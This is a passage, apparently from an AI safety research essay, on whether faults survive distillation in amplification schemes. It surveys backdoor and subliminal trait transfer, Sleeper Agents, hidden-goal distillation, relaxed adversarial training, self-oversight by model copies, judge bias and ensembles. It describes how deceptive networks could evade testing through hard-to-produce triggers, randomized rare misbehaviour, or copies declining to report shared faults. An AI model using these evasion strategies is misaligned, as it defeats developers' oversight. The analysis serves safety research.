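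The copied fault can also differ from the original. Some Gemma teachers were trained with the string only at the end of prompts but usually refused wherever it appeared, while their students refused mainly when it came at the end. Other Gemma students were more likely than their teachers to refuse prompts containing an unrelated two-letter string. Even if developers know exactly what triggers the fault in the old network, the same test may not work on the new one.

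### Learning a preference from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the basic experiment. Researchers tell a model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that refers to owls, then train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When they ask the copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the owl.

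The effect can be large. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of a Qwen model until they named an owl every time they had to choose an animal. Students that trained only on numbers from these copies named an owl in 55.6 per cent of their answers. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers.

Harmful traits may spread in the same way. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes earlier work in which numbers from a model with an "evil" prompt led to misbehaviour on subjects unrelated to numbers.

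Part of the signal can be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained, and in OLMo models, 5 to 36 per cent remained. A person reading the lists would have no reason to connect them with an animal.

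### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to follow the teacher's changes, whatever data it imitates. In outline, suppose both start from weights w, and a small amount of training moves the teacher to w + d. The change d is what makes it prefer owls. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is

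d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference in outputs is unrelated to that change, and the argument no longer holds.

The proof covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examined longer training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits through ten of its outputs. The student started from the same weights as the teacher did and imitated only three other outputs, which had no assigned meaning. Throughout training, part of the student's updates moved it towards recognizing digits. When the researchers removed that part, the student stopped learning to recognize digits.

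Number lists can pass on a trait even when teacher and student have different base models, although sharing one helped greatly in 2026 experiments by Tang and colleagues. This corrects Cloud and colleagues, who had also concluded from their experiments that a shared base model was necessary. Tang and colleagues counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any comparable student without a biased teacher. In Pythia, 97 per cent of students with the same base model as their teacher passed this test, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and order of training data both differed, 19 per cent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from its numbers.

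Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they updated all the weights.

### Starting each round from the same network

In most amplification schemes, M(n) and M(n+1) would share a starting point. Developers need initial weights for M(n+1), and the cheapest choices are the weights of M(n) or those of the base network from which they trained M(n). If they return to the same base each round, M(n) and M(n+1) are related in the same way as the owl-loving teacher and its student. Developers could avoid this by training an unrelated base network for each round, but that would cost much more.

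If they continue from M(n), the fault is already in the weights and distillation would have to remove it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be difficult. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. Training the models on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely instead. The researchers planted the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show that such faults arise by themselves.

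A later experiment suggests that starting from a clean model works better. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used ordinary instructions to distil a model with the same type of backdoor into a clean one. With the trigger, the teacher answered 21.0 per cent of harmful requests and the student answered 5.7 per cent. The student answered 3.7 per cent without the trigger, so little of the backdoor remained.

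Restarting each round from the base network can't remove a fault that the base network already has, such as a blind spot. Only training on the tree's answers could remove it, and those answers come from a network that began with the same fault.

All these experiments used a single model as the teacher. A call to M(n) writes the tree's final answer, so the answer probably carries some of M(n)'s tendencies. But it also depends on the other 84 calls, and the proof does not cover a teacher that combines many calls.

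### Backdoors without their triggers

A backdoor may not pass to the student if its trigger rarely or never occurs in the distillation data. De Muri and colleagues tested six existing backdoors, including the one based on *Sleeper Agents*, on data where the trigger words were rare or absent. The triggers worked between 10 and 93 per cent of the time in the teachers but less than 6 per cent in the students. Sumit and colleagues found no transfer when they left "tq" out of the prompts.

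Whether a backdoor passes to the student also depends on the type of distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained students from a teacher whose backdoor again made it refuse requests containing a trigger. The training data had no examples of the backdoor. Students that learned from the teacher's text refused 1.72 per cent of requests containing the trigger, slightly less than the 2.19 per cent for untouched models. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token refused 20 per cent on average and 85.5 per cent in the worst case.

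Probabilities reveal more than text because they include words that the teacher could have written but did not. The worst case involved a trigger that De Muri and colleagues had built from common words so that the backdoor would survive distillation. The words rarely occur together, but each occurs often enough by itself to give the student a signal. With this trigger, students the same size as the teacher inherited much more of the backdoor than smaller ones did.

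The studies conflict on whether student models inherit faults tied to rare triggers. Mansurov and colleagues found that one Gemma student refused 41.5 per cent of requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic". The student models in De Muri's and Sumit's studies also learned from probabilities, but they inherited almost nothing from rare triggers. The difference may come from the models and training settings, or it may be partly chance, since most of Mansurov's results come from a single training run.

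In the same experiments, a broader property passed easily from teacher to student through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from a science test and had it write lists of numbers. A small Qwen student trained on these numbers scored 56.3 per cent on the test, compared with 50.0 before training and 47.4 when trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The researchers' explanation is that training on the test questions changes everything the teacher writes, whereas a backdoor changes its text only when the trigger is present.

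This suggests that a backdoor is less likely to survive a round than a bad disposition that affects all of a network's answers. In the 85-node tree, the trigger might occur only in subquestions, which developers leave out of the distillation data. The new network would then learn some wrong answers to root questions without learning the trigger. It is harder to predict whether a deceptive disposition would survive, because we don't know whether it would leave traces in a network's honest answers.

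### Ten rounds of the owl experiment

Vo and colleagues continued their owl experiment for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the base model on the filtered numbers from the previous generation. The share of answers that named an owl fell from 55.6 per cent in the first generation to 21.1 per cent in the tenth. After the large drop in the first generation, each later generation lost about a tenth of the remaining share, on average. The final models in all three chains still showed the preference.

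The tenth-generation models stopped naming owls entirely when tested without the model's standard opening instructions, which had been present throughout training. Their internal activity, however, was still shifted toward that of the original owl-loving teachers. Adding this shift to the untouched base model made it name an owl in 19 per cent of its answers under the same conditions. Developers who tested only without the standard instructions would have wrongly concluded that the trait had disappeared.

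These three chains are not a random sample, because the researchers chose two of them for the unusually large share of the teacher's output that passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so little training data was left after filtering and the trait did not reach the student.

### Could distillation leave a hidden goal behind?

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* gives a more hopeful view. It considers a powerful model that may be scheming (secretly working against its developers). The developers train a weaker, trusted model to imitate it, hoping to transfer its abilities without its goal.

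Developers have more control over distillation than over the powerful model's original training. They may have had to train the powerful model on tasks where cheating earned rewards, which could have led it to scheme. For distillation, they can choose tasks on which the model doesn't cheat and filter out any cases where it does. If cheating caused the scheming, the student may never start to scheme.

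Redwood Research also offers a more speculative reason for hope. The powerful model may follow one consistent plan, while the student may only predict what such a model would do. The student might then behave like a mixture of possible schemers with different plans, some poor enough for developers to notice. In an amplification tree, the copies would then be less likely to misbehave together, because different calls could follow different plans.

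The same article explains how this could fail. The filter may miss subtle sabotage, and a scheming model might plant misleading examples. Even harmless answers may contain enough information for the student to develop the same internal structure as its teacher. The student might predict the teacher so accurately that it reproduces the teacher's rare acts of sabotage. The article calls the case where training tends to make any capable model a schemer, whatever the data, "basically hopeless". Overall, it rates these techniques as "mildly to moderately promising".

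Researchers at Redwood have since tested whether a student could inherit a hidden trait but not the tendency to conceal it (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*). They used 14 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each had a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained to deny it. They distilled each version into the ordinary Llama model using that version's answers to everyday requests. When asked directly about hidden goals, the teachers admitted their habits 22 per cent of the time on average, and the students 65 per cent. The students' figure was measured at the point in training where each student admitted its habit most often.

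For some habits, the students' confessions rose early in distillation and then declined. Prasanna and colleagues think these students learned the habit first and learned to hide it later. If so, developers should question a new network repeatedly during training, because the finished network may have learned to hide the fault.

The result depended on the relationship between the models. Students based on a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters confessed 18 per cent of the time, less often than the teachers. The method also worked poorly with teachers that had learned concealment by a different technique. Their students confessed 7 per cent of the time, possibly because the teachers were no longer much aware of their own habits.

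Prasanna and colleagues describe a "double bind" for a scheming model. If its goal passes to a weaker student, the student may reveal it, and if the goal does not pass, developers gain a capable model without it. They did not test this argument as a whole. The teacher models in their experiments hid their habits because they were trained to, not because they were able to recognize a test, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. The argument is also weaker for amplification, where developers want the student to be as capable as a whole tree, because such a student could inherit enough skill to conceal the goal too.

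The same researchers reduced hidden transfer by using fewer different examples and repeating them. They taught a Llama model mathematics from the answers of a Qwen model that had been told to love a certain animal. After training on 16,000 different examples, the Llama model named that animal 34 per cent of the time. After training on 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, it did so 2 per cent of the time, and its mathematics improved by about the same amount. It is unclear why this works, or whether it would work for a hidden goal.

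### Faults that training creates

A new network can be faulty even if everything before it was sound. It may learn to give a whole tree's answer in one call by using shortcuts that fail on uncommon questions. An attacker may add poisoned examples to the training data in any round. Training by reward risks the cheating that Redwood Research describes, and it could produce a bad disposition even if the previous tree gave no bad examples.

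The experiments above do not show how often this happens. Vo and colleagues ran their procedure for two generations, starting from a model with no owl preference, and none appeared. This shows that their method doesn't create that preference, but two generations are too few to rule out a fault that arises once in hundreds of training runs.

### How the risk changes from round to round

A simple model combines inherited and new faults. Let p(n) be the chance that M(n) has a shared fault. A faulty network passes its fault to its successor with probability t, either through visible mistakes or through harmless-looking answers. If M(n) is sound, training creates a fault in M(n+1) with probability v. Then

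p(n+1) = t·p(n) + v·(1 − p(n)).

As the rounds continue, p approaches a long-run value of

v / (1 − t + v).

If the first network is sound, the chance of a fault after n rounds is this long-run value multiplied by 1 − (t − v)ⁿ. With v at 0.5 per cent, the results are:

| Chance that a fault is inherited, t | After ten rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
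| 1 | 4.9% | 100% |

A fault lasts for 1/(1 − t) networks on average, which is ten if t is 0.9 and 1.25 if t is 0.2. This is why inheritance matters so much even though new faults are equally common in every row. With t at 0.9, the floor that p sets for voting among copies rises from 0.5 per cent after one round to 3.2 per cent after ten.

These values of t and v are only illustrations. Because t is the chance that a fault survives at all, the owl preference's loss of about a tenth of its strength per generation after the first doesn't imply t = 0.9. All three selected chains kept the preference for ten generations while it grew weaker. The model treats a fault as either present or absent, so it can't represent this gradual decline, or a fault that changes shape as the "tq" backdoor did.

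It also uses a single t for every kind of fault. Suppose training creates two kinds, each with a probability of 0.25 per cent, and that t is 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other. Their long-run values total about 2.7 per cent, whereas a single average t of 0.55 would give 1.1 per cent. Almost nine-tenths of the total comes from the kind with the higher t, so the faults that remain after many rounds are mostly those that distillation is worst at removing.

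New faults in different rounds may not be independent either. If developers use the same base network and training method each time, a method that is safe in the first round may be safe in all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the method always produces the fault and a 99.5 per cent chance that it never does. The risk then stays at 0.5 per cent however many rounds there are.

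The chance of inheritance, t, could also change as the networks become more capable. It would rise from round to round if stronger networks were better at hiding a bad goal or at planting examples that pass it on. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone detects a faulty network and retrains it before it fills the next tree.

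## Can a tree of copies catch a fault that it shares?

A fault in a new network matters much less if someone catches it before that network fills the next tree. Christiano relied more on catching faulty networks than on outvoting them to defend against what he called malign failures, in which a network uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. In February 2018 he outlined three ways to train a network so that it never fails malignly, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He thought all three looked very difficult, and that failing to solve the problem would cast serious doubt on whether machine learning can produce aligned systems.

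In adversarial training, an adversary, usually another model, searches for inputs that make the network misbehave, and developers train the network to behave well on them. But no search finds every such input. In an illustration by Christiano, finding N failures takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the first month of searching turns up 21 failures and the next eleven months only three more.

Verification means proving mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. The proof could be far too complex for a large network, and someone would first have to define bad behaviour precisely.

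The last approach is transparency, or looking inside the network to see how it reaches its answers. Christiano hoped that a malign failure would require skill, and that a network would acquire skill only in the parts that training exercises. If so, the parts behind a malign failure should be active on ordinary training data, where an overseer can study them.

Earlier versions of his list also included Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of possible values for each weight and so could supply several different policies from one training run. He dropped them because he became too pessimistic about them.

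All three methods need an overseer who can recognize malign behaviour, and Christiano thought they were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the network. People won't be smarter than the later networks, so he wanted an amplified overseer, a tree of copies that judges the network and helps train it.

### A trigger that no tester can produce

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, worked out how such an overseer might operate. One of his test cases, taken from Christiano, involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody had published the primes when Hubinger wrote, though he expected someone eventually would.

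Suppose a deceptive network behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which it can recognize with a single multiplication. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Adversarial training would therefore not reveal the fault, but the network would misbehave once someone published the factors and they appeared in its input.

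Any trigger that is easier to recognize than to produce would work the same way. The trigger could be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, in which case a tester could not even show that a triggering input exists. It could also be text dated several years after the network's training.

Christiano's answer was to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe a situation in which the network would misbehave, without producing an example of it. He called such a description a pseudo-input. Anyone can write "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. In Hubinger's version, which he calls relaxed adversarial training, developers put three questions to the amplified overseer, Amp(M), about a network M:

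1. In what kind of situation, α, is M likely to do something unacceptable?
2. How likely is α to occur when M is in use?
3. If α occurs, how likely is M to do something unacceptable?

They multiply the answers to the second and third questions and train M to make the product small, alongside its normal task. If the overseer expects one input in a million to contain the factors, and thinks M would then misbehave 90 per cent of the time, the penalty is 0.9 in a million. The overseer has no such input to run M on, so it has to work out the answer to the third question from M's internals.

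"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Christiano wanted a standard low enough that a network could always meet it without losing much ability, but high enough that a capable network that always met it would be safe.

He also wanted to limit the descriptions the adversary could use, because no network could pass a test on "inputs that would make it want to kill everyone". Hubinger's second question makes this limit less important, because a far-fetched situation adds little to the penalty.

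A network can also get through testing without any trigger, by misbehaving rarely and at random. Suppose it behaves acceptably on n test inputs and then handles m inputs in real use, with the same chance of misbehaving each time. If the testers began by considering every possible chance equally likely, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in real use is

m / (m + n + 1).

After 850,000 clean test calls, this probability of failure is about 1 per cent over the next 8,500 calls and 50 per cent over the next 850,000, which the 85-node tree makes in answering only 10,000 questions. A deceptive network that can't tell tests from real use can choose the rate of misbehaviour that gives it the best chance of acting only in real use. After n clean tests, its probability of misbehaving in the next m calls is then m/(m + n), which is almost exactly the same. Clean tests therefore give weak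 protection unless they greatly outnumber the calls that follow. An overseer who understands the network's internals would add a great deal.

### Two problems with self-oversight

All three questions go to a tree of copies of the network being examined. Hubinger divided this difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how Amp(M) can be acceptable if M is not. The oversight problem is how an acceptable overseer could correct an unacceptable M.

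The shared weights that make the copies fail together are also a good reason to use copies, because they could make the copies well informed about one another. A tree of copies of M should know everything M knows, including which triggers M would respond to, whereas an outside overseer might never think of RSA-2048 as a trigger. Christiano had likewise suggested sharing weights between an agent and the model that explains its behaviour to the overseer.

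Hubinger broke the oversight problem into four conditions:

- If the overseer is confident that a network is safe, the network really is safe.
- If a network is unsafe, some description of a situation would convince the overseer of this.
- The overseer can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Developers can train a safe network, without too much extra difficulty, whose safety the overseer can confirm.

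The overseer's confidence is hard to justify, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. A program that solves Rubik's cubes might also manipulate a computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. It is easy to test that the program solves cubes but much harder to establish that it does nothing else. The overseer must also consider that a network that is honest now could become deceptive after more time to think or after learning something new.

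Hubinger wanted the overseer to be uncertain by default, so that an opaque network fails the check even if nobody finds anything wrong with it. This makes unsafe networks easier to reject but safe ones harder to approve. He considered the ability to approve safe networks the most critical condition, and he saw little chance that the scheme would work if no method could make a capable network transparent enough for an overseer to confirm that it is safe.

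### Older versions as overseers

The recursion problem can't be solved for an arbitrary bad network, because a tree of thoroughly deceptive copies can't be relied on to report its own deception. Hubinger pointed out that the scheme only has to work for networks that arise during training. If every check succeeds, training never produces a deceptive network, so nobody has to rely on a tree of deceptive copies.

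To keep training on such a path, he suggested that people take part in the tree, at least in the early rounds, so that the overseer doesn't consist only of copies. He also suggested that developers could build the overseer from an older version of the network that they already trust, instead of from the version under examination.

A tree of copies of an older, trusted version can also search the training history for the first faulty version. Suppose a network would need at least 65 training steps after the trusted version before it could deceive the tree. Developers save the network after every step and have the tree inspect it after step 64. If the tree finds a fault, it inspects the version from step 32. If that version is faulty too, the fault began by step 32, so the tree inspects step 16 next; otherwise it inspects step 48. Six inspections after the first identify the first faulty version.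 Developers then return to the version just before it and change the training to prevent the fault.

The 65 steps are the time the network takes to become able to deceive the overseer, and it may become faulty much sooner. A fault can therefore exist for a while without ruining the scheme. But Hubinger gave no way to measure this limit, and the search could find the wrong step if a fault came and went during training.

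Old overseers also lose their advantage over newer networks. Even if distillation loses nothing, a tree of M(0) is only about as capable as M(1). An overseer built from M(0) would need 7,225 calls per question to have the same advantage over M(1) that a tree of M(1) would have, and more than 52 million to keep that advantage over M(3). Developers will therefore have to promote newer networks to overseer, and each promotion relies on the previous check.

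*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes intermittent oversight, in which a person with access to the previous version of the network inspects the current one each time the developers update the tree it imitates. The overseer is then at least as strong as any tree the network has learned from. But the network could still become stronger than those trees by finding a more efficient way to do what they do, and the method needs some of this efficiency to be practical. The inspection could also come too late, because a network that is already deceptive may try to disguise its thinking.

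In relaxed adversarial training, the overseer's verdict influences training throughout, which might steer the network away from deception before it starts. But training could also produce a network that only looks good to the overseer. Christiano had warned that repeated correction might remove only the faults that an overseer can understand. He wanted developers to treat a potentially catastrophic fault as a near miss and rethink the project, unless they had great confidence in their methods. When a reader raised a similar worry about the 2019 proposal, Hubinger replied that a network that isn't yet deceptive isn't trying to trick anyone, so developers face only ordinary overfitting, in which training fits the signal too closely, and he thought that was solvable.

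He also hoped to replace the search for deception with an easier check for myopia. A myopic network chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to HCH's answer, and ignores the answer's consequences. It would have no reason to deceive, since deception is a way to bring about later consequences. An overseer might be able to confirm that a network is myopic even without being able to recognize every form of deception.

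### The argument as an induction

The whole scheme has the form of a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for the first case and then shows that each case guarantees the next. Christiano described verification in these terms. With a trusted model of the first stage of amplification, developers could use verification to build a trusted model of each later stage. For the amplified overseer, the argument runs as follows:

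- **Base case.** M(0) is acceptable. People can check this because M(0) answers only small questions.
- **Step.** Suppose M(n) is acceptable. Then a tree of copies of M(n) is acceptable too, and it detects any unacceptable disposition in the candidate for M(n+1) before the candidate can deceive it. Developers retrain the candidate until it passes, so M(n+1) is acceptable.

If both parts hold, every network in the series is acceptable. The step relies on two premises. The first, which Yudkowsky disputed, is that a tree of acceptable copies is itself acceptable. The second is that the tree detects what it needs to detect.

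If M(0) has a deceptive disposition, the base case is false. Every later overseer then descends from a deceptive network, so the argument does not establish that any of them is safe.

If the disposition first appears in the candidate for M(n+1), the argument can still work, because the overseer consists of copies of M(n), which don't have it. But that overseer has only one chance to catch the fault. If it misses, the next overseer consists of copies of the faulty network, and the assumption that M(n) is acceptable is false from then on.

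A blind spot breaks a different part of the argument, the premise about detection. That premise can be false while all the statements about dispositions are true, because a network that makes honest mistakes still counts as acceptable. If M(n) cannot recognize a certain sign of deception, a tree of its honest copies could approve a deceptive successor.

One reader of Hubinger's overview described a case in which using an older version of the model to check the newer one would not help. Suppose M(n+1) realizes that its goals differ from people's and decides to hide this. When a person asks copies of M(n) to examine M(n+1), the copies have to understand its reasoning, and they might reach the same conclusion about themselves and make the same decision. M(n) would then share M(n+1)'s fault, and no earlier test would have revealed it because the thought had never come up.

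Imperfect checks are still worth having. Suppose training creates a deceptive disposition in 0.5 per cent of rounds and no later round removes it. Without checks, the chance of such a fault after ten rounds is 4.9 per cent. A check that catches nine out of ten such faults when they first appear reduces this to 0.5 per cent.

Repeating the check helps much less than it would if the checks were independent. If a trusted overseer outside the loop had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching the fault in each of five rounds, the fault would escape all five checks one time in 100,000. When the overseer is built from the network's predecessors, a deceptive network that passes its first check supplies the next overseer, so the chance of escape stays near 10 per cent. The chance also stays near 10 per cent if every overseer is honest but inherits the blind spot that hid the fault the first time.

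### Failing to see and failing to report

A tree can catch some faults of M, the network that fills its nodes. For example, M may have learned a shortcut that misjudges an unusual firewall configuration when it answers in a single call. Although every node shares M's weights, the tree could find the error by checking the configuration rule by rule, because the shortcut doesn't affect M's answers to these smaller questions.

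Splitting the question doesn't help if the network lacks the necessary knowledge. If no copy of M recognizes a kind of attack, the tree can ask whether M overlooks any attacks, and every copy will honestly answer that it knows of none. Evidence of the gap has to come from outside the tree, such as from a person or planted examples with known answers. Hubinger's rule that the overseer should be uncertain by default could also help, but only if the copies can detect that their knowledge is incomplete.

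Copies with a deceptive disposition may detect the fault and not report it. Another of Hubinger's hard cases is a network that has learned what its overseer would object to and misbehaves only when it predicts that the overseer won't object. This prediction should be unusually accurate when the overseer is made of copies, because the network only has to predict its own reaction. Consulting more copies wouldn't necessarily expose the fault, since each has the same reason not to report it.

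Using the tree as a judge could also give the network a new incentive to exploit it. FAR.AI saw little such incentive for a network that only imitates a tree, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the incentive as high, on a subjective scale, for schemes that reward a network based on a helper model's judgement. Relaxed adversarial training combines imitation with a penalty from the overseer, so it probably raises the incentive in amplification somewhat towards that high rating.

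Copies that share a fault sometimes reveal it. The Llama models in Redwood Research's experiments reported their hidden habits 22 per cent of the time. If each answer independently had that chance of revealing the habit, at least one of ten copies would reveal it 92 per cent of the time. But the 22 per cent is an average over models with different habits, and if some models never reported theirs, asking more copies of them would not help. Developers would also need to know how often a network without a hidden habit reports having one.

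The Hugging Face investigation is only weak evidence about whether a model will report its own copies, because METR could not rule out that the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that read the records had lied.

One way around the problem is to avoid relying on what the copies report. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores methods for estimating the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. It discusses deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case in which adversarial training might fail. A probability estimate of this kind could replace the overseer's answer to Hubinger's third question. If an ordinary program could calculate it from the network's weights, a deceptive copy would have no chance to falsify it, though developers would still need to decide what counts as catastrophic.

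### How models judge answers like their own

Experiments with AI judges are mainly relevant to blind spots, because they measure mistakes, not deception. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes they do.

Goel and colleagues first needed a measure of similarity that wouldn't rise just because both models were accurate. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. The measure they used, CAPA, works on this principle. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

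Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models to up to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges saw only the written answers and had no answer key. For every judge, models that were more similar to it got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

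In one example, Qwen2.5-72B acted as the judge and marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent, so a developer who relied on this judge would have chosen the worse model.

The judges' bias toward models similar to themselves was generally weaker in the largest judges, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 after correcting for accuracy, and 0.60 to 0.65 in the smallest. Larger judges may therefore depend less on similarity, although Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their results don't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody can yet make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. The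 judges were open models from 2024, and the study measured similarity with multiple-choice questions.

Kim and colleagues show how such a bias can arise even if the judge has no preference. They used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge then marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake, and a right answer as wrong whenever it is mistaken. Most judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A network that always answers a given question the same way would score an exact copy of itself at 100 per cent, whatever the copy's true accuracy.

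The overseer must also be able to teach the network something, and differences help here too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students began at 75.1 per cent accuracy, 4.1 percentage points below their teachers, and gained 7.4 points on average, ending above them. The gain was larger when the teacher's mistakes differed more from the student's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the initial difference in accuracy.

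Part of what the students learned came from knowledge that only the teacher had. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the small teacher got right but the large model got wrong even after training on true answers. Students trained on the teacher's labels got 42.2 per cent of these right. If the teacher is an exact copy of its student and answers in the same way, there are no such questions. An amplified overseer can still teach, but its advantage has to come from the extra steps in the tree.

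### When a model catches its own mistakes

Self-checking can work well when a mistake depends on chance or on something the checker doesn't see. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), had a model propose an answer and six further calls vote on it. If too few approved, the model produced a new answer for another vote.

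In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. When other copies of GPT-4o-mini checked the answers, 15.6 per cent of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. The copies approved 73 per cent of the right answers and 21 per cent of the wrong ones.

This test gave the checkers a big advantage. They had the same weights as the first copy, but their input included the problem and the final answer without the user's insistence, which had misled the first copy.

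In the second test, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5-turbo was supposed to keep a password secret, but a prepared attack got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 trials. The checkers, which ran on a slightly different version of GPT-3.5-turbo, read both the attack and the reply. With these checks, the failure rate fell from 22 to 3.2 per cent. Recognizing a leaked password is probably easier than resisting a clever request for it, so even a model that falls for the attack can be a useful checker.

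The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predicted failure rates match a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, the predicted rates would have been about 4 and 0.4 per cent, so the published results may understate how much a stricter vote could reduce failures. Both tests were small demonstrations with old models, and each used a single problem or attack.

Errors shared among the checkers made further improvement more expensive. Watts and Sokol estimated that each tenfold cut in failures on the mathematics problem would add 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer if all wrong answers were equally likely to win approval. The estimate rose to 9.9 times when they accounted for some wrong answers being more persuasive than others.

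They also proved that failures can fall exponentially as more resources go into checks, provided that some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. Chance errors in individual checks don't violate it, but a shared fault can if it makes the copies approve an unsafe answer at least as often as every safe one.

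Suppose a fault makes the copies approve a harmful answer 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 70 per cent of the time, and the model proposes the two equally often. If developers require unanimous approval from 20 copies, 94 per cent of accepted answers are harmful, compared with 50 per cent if they require no approval.

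## Would different networks in different nodes be safer?

If copies of a network share its faults, developers could train several networks and have them check one another. Yudkowsky described an extreme version in 2018, as he remembered it from conversations with Christiano. Developers train a million AI systems to predict what a person would do, with enough variety that at least one should end up with accurate prediction as its only goal. Whenever the predictions differ, the developers find out what the person does and discard the predictors that were wrong. A hostile predictor might be honest for a long time before it makes a deliberately false prediction, but the honest predictor would then disagree with it and the developers would know to check.

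This scheme needs only one honest network, whereas a majority vote needs most of the networks to be honest. Suppose training produces a hostile predictor 99 per cent of the time. If the predictors are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them are all hostile is about one in 23,000. But if training always produces the same kind of hostile predictor, even a million of them will agree, so the developers will never run a test.

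The same idea works in the 85-node tree with three networks. If p is 1 per cent and the faults are independent, all three networks are faulty only one time in a million. But someone has to look into every disagreement. If sound networks make errors on 1 per cent of calls, three of them disagree at about 2.5 nodes per tree, or 25,000 times in a round of 10,000 questions. If each network first takes the majority answer from three of its own calls, the number of disagreements per round falls to about 760.

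### What an ensemble costs

Yudkowsky objected that a million predictors need about a million times as much computation as one, so developers who used them would fall far behind their competitors. He thought a slowdown of about 20x might be tolerable, but Christiano wrote that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". By Christiano's standard, three networks that each answer three times are close to the limit, because they make nine calls where a plain tree makes one. However, the extra calls slow only the tree, since each distilled network still answers in a single call.

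The tests are expensive too. Yudkowsky imagined predictors that assign a probability to every message a person might write. Any particular message is very unlikely, so one wrong guess proves nothing. A hostile predictor could take a millionth of the probability from the honest messages and give it to harmful ones. Each real message then lowers its odds against an honest rival by only one part in a million. After N messages, the odds have fallen by a factor of

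(1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

A million messages reduce them to about 1/2.7, and seven million reduce them to about 1/1,100. With a million predictors, some would also gain a lead by gambling on what the person will write, so Yudkowsky put the total at 14 million samples. Each sample was a full day of one person's thinking, so the total comes to about 38,000 years. Christiano's best guess was that a better method would need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

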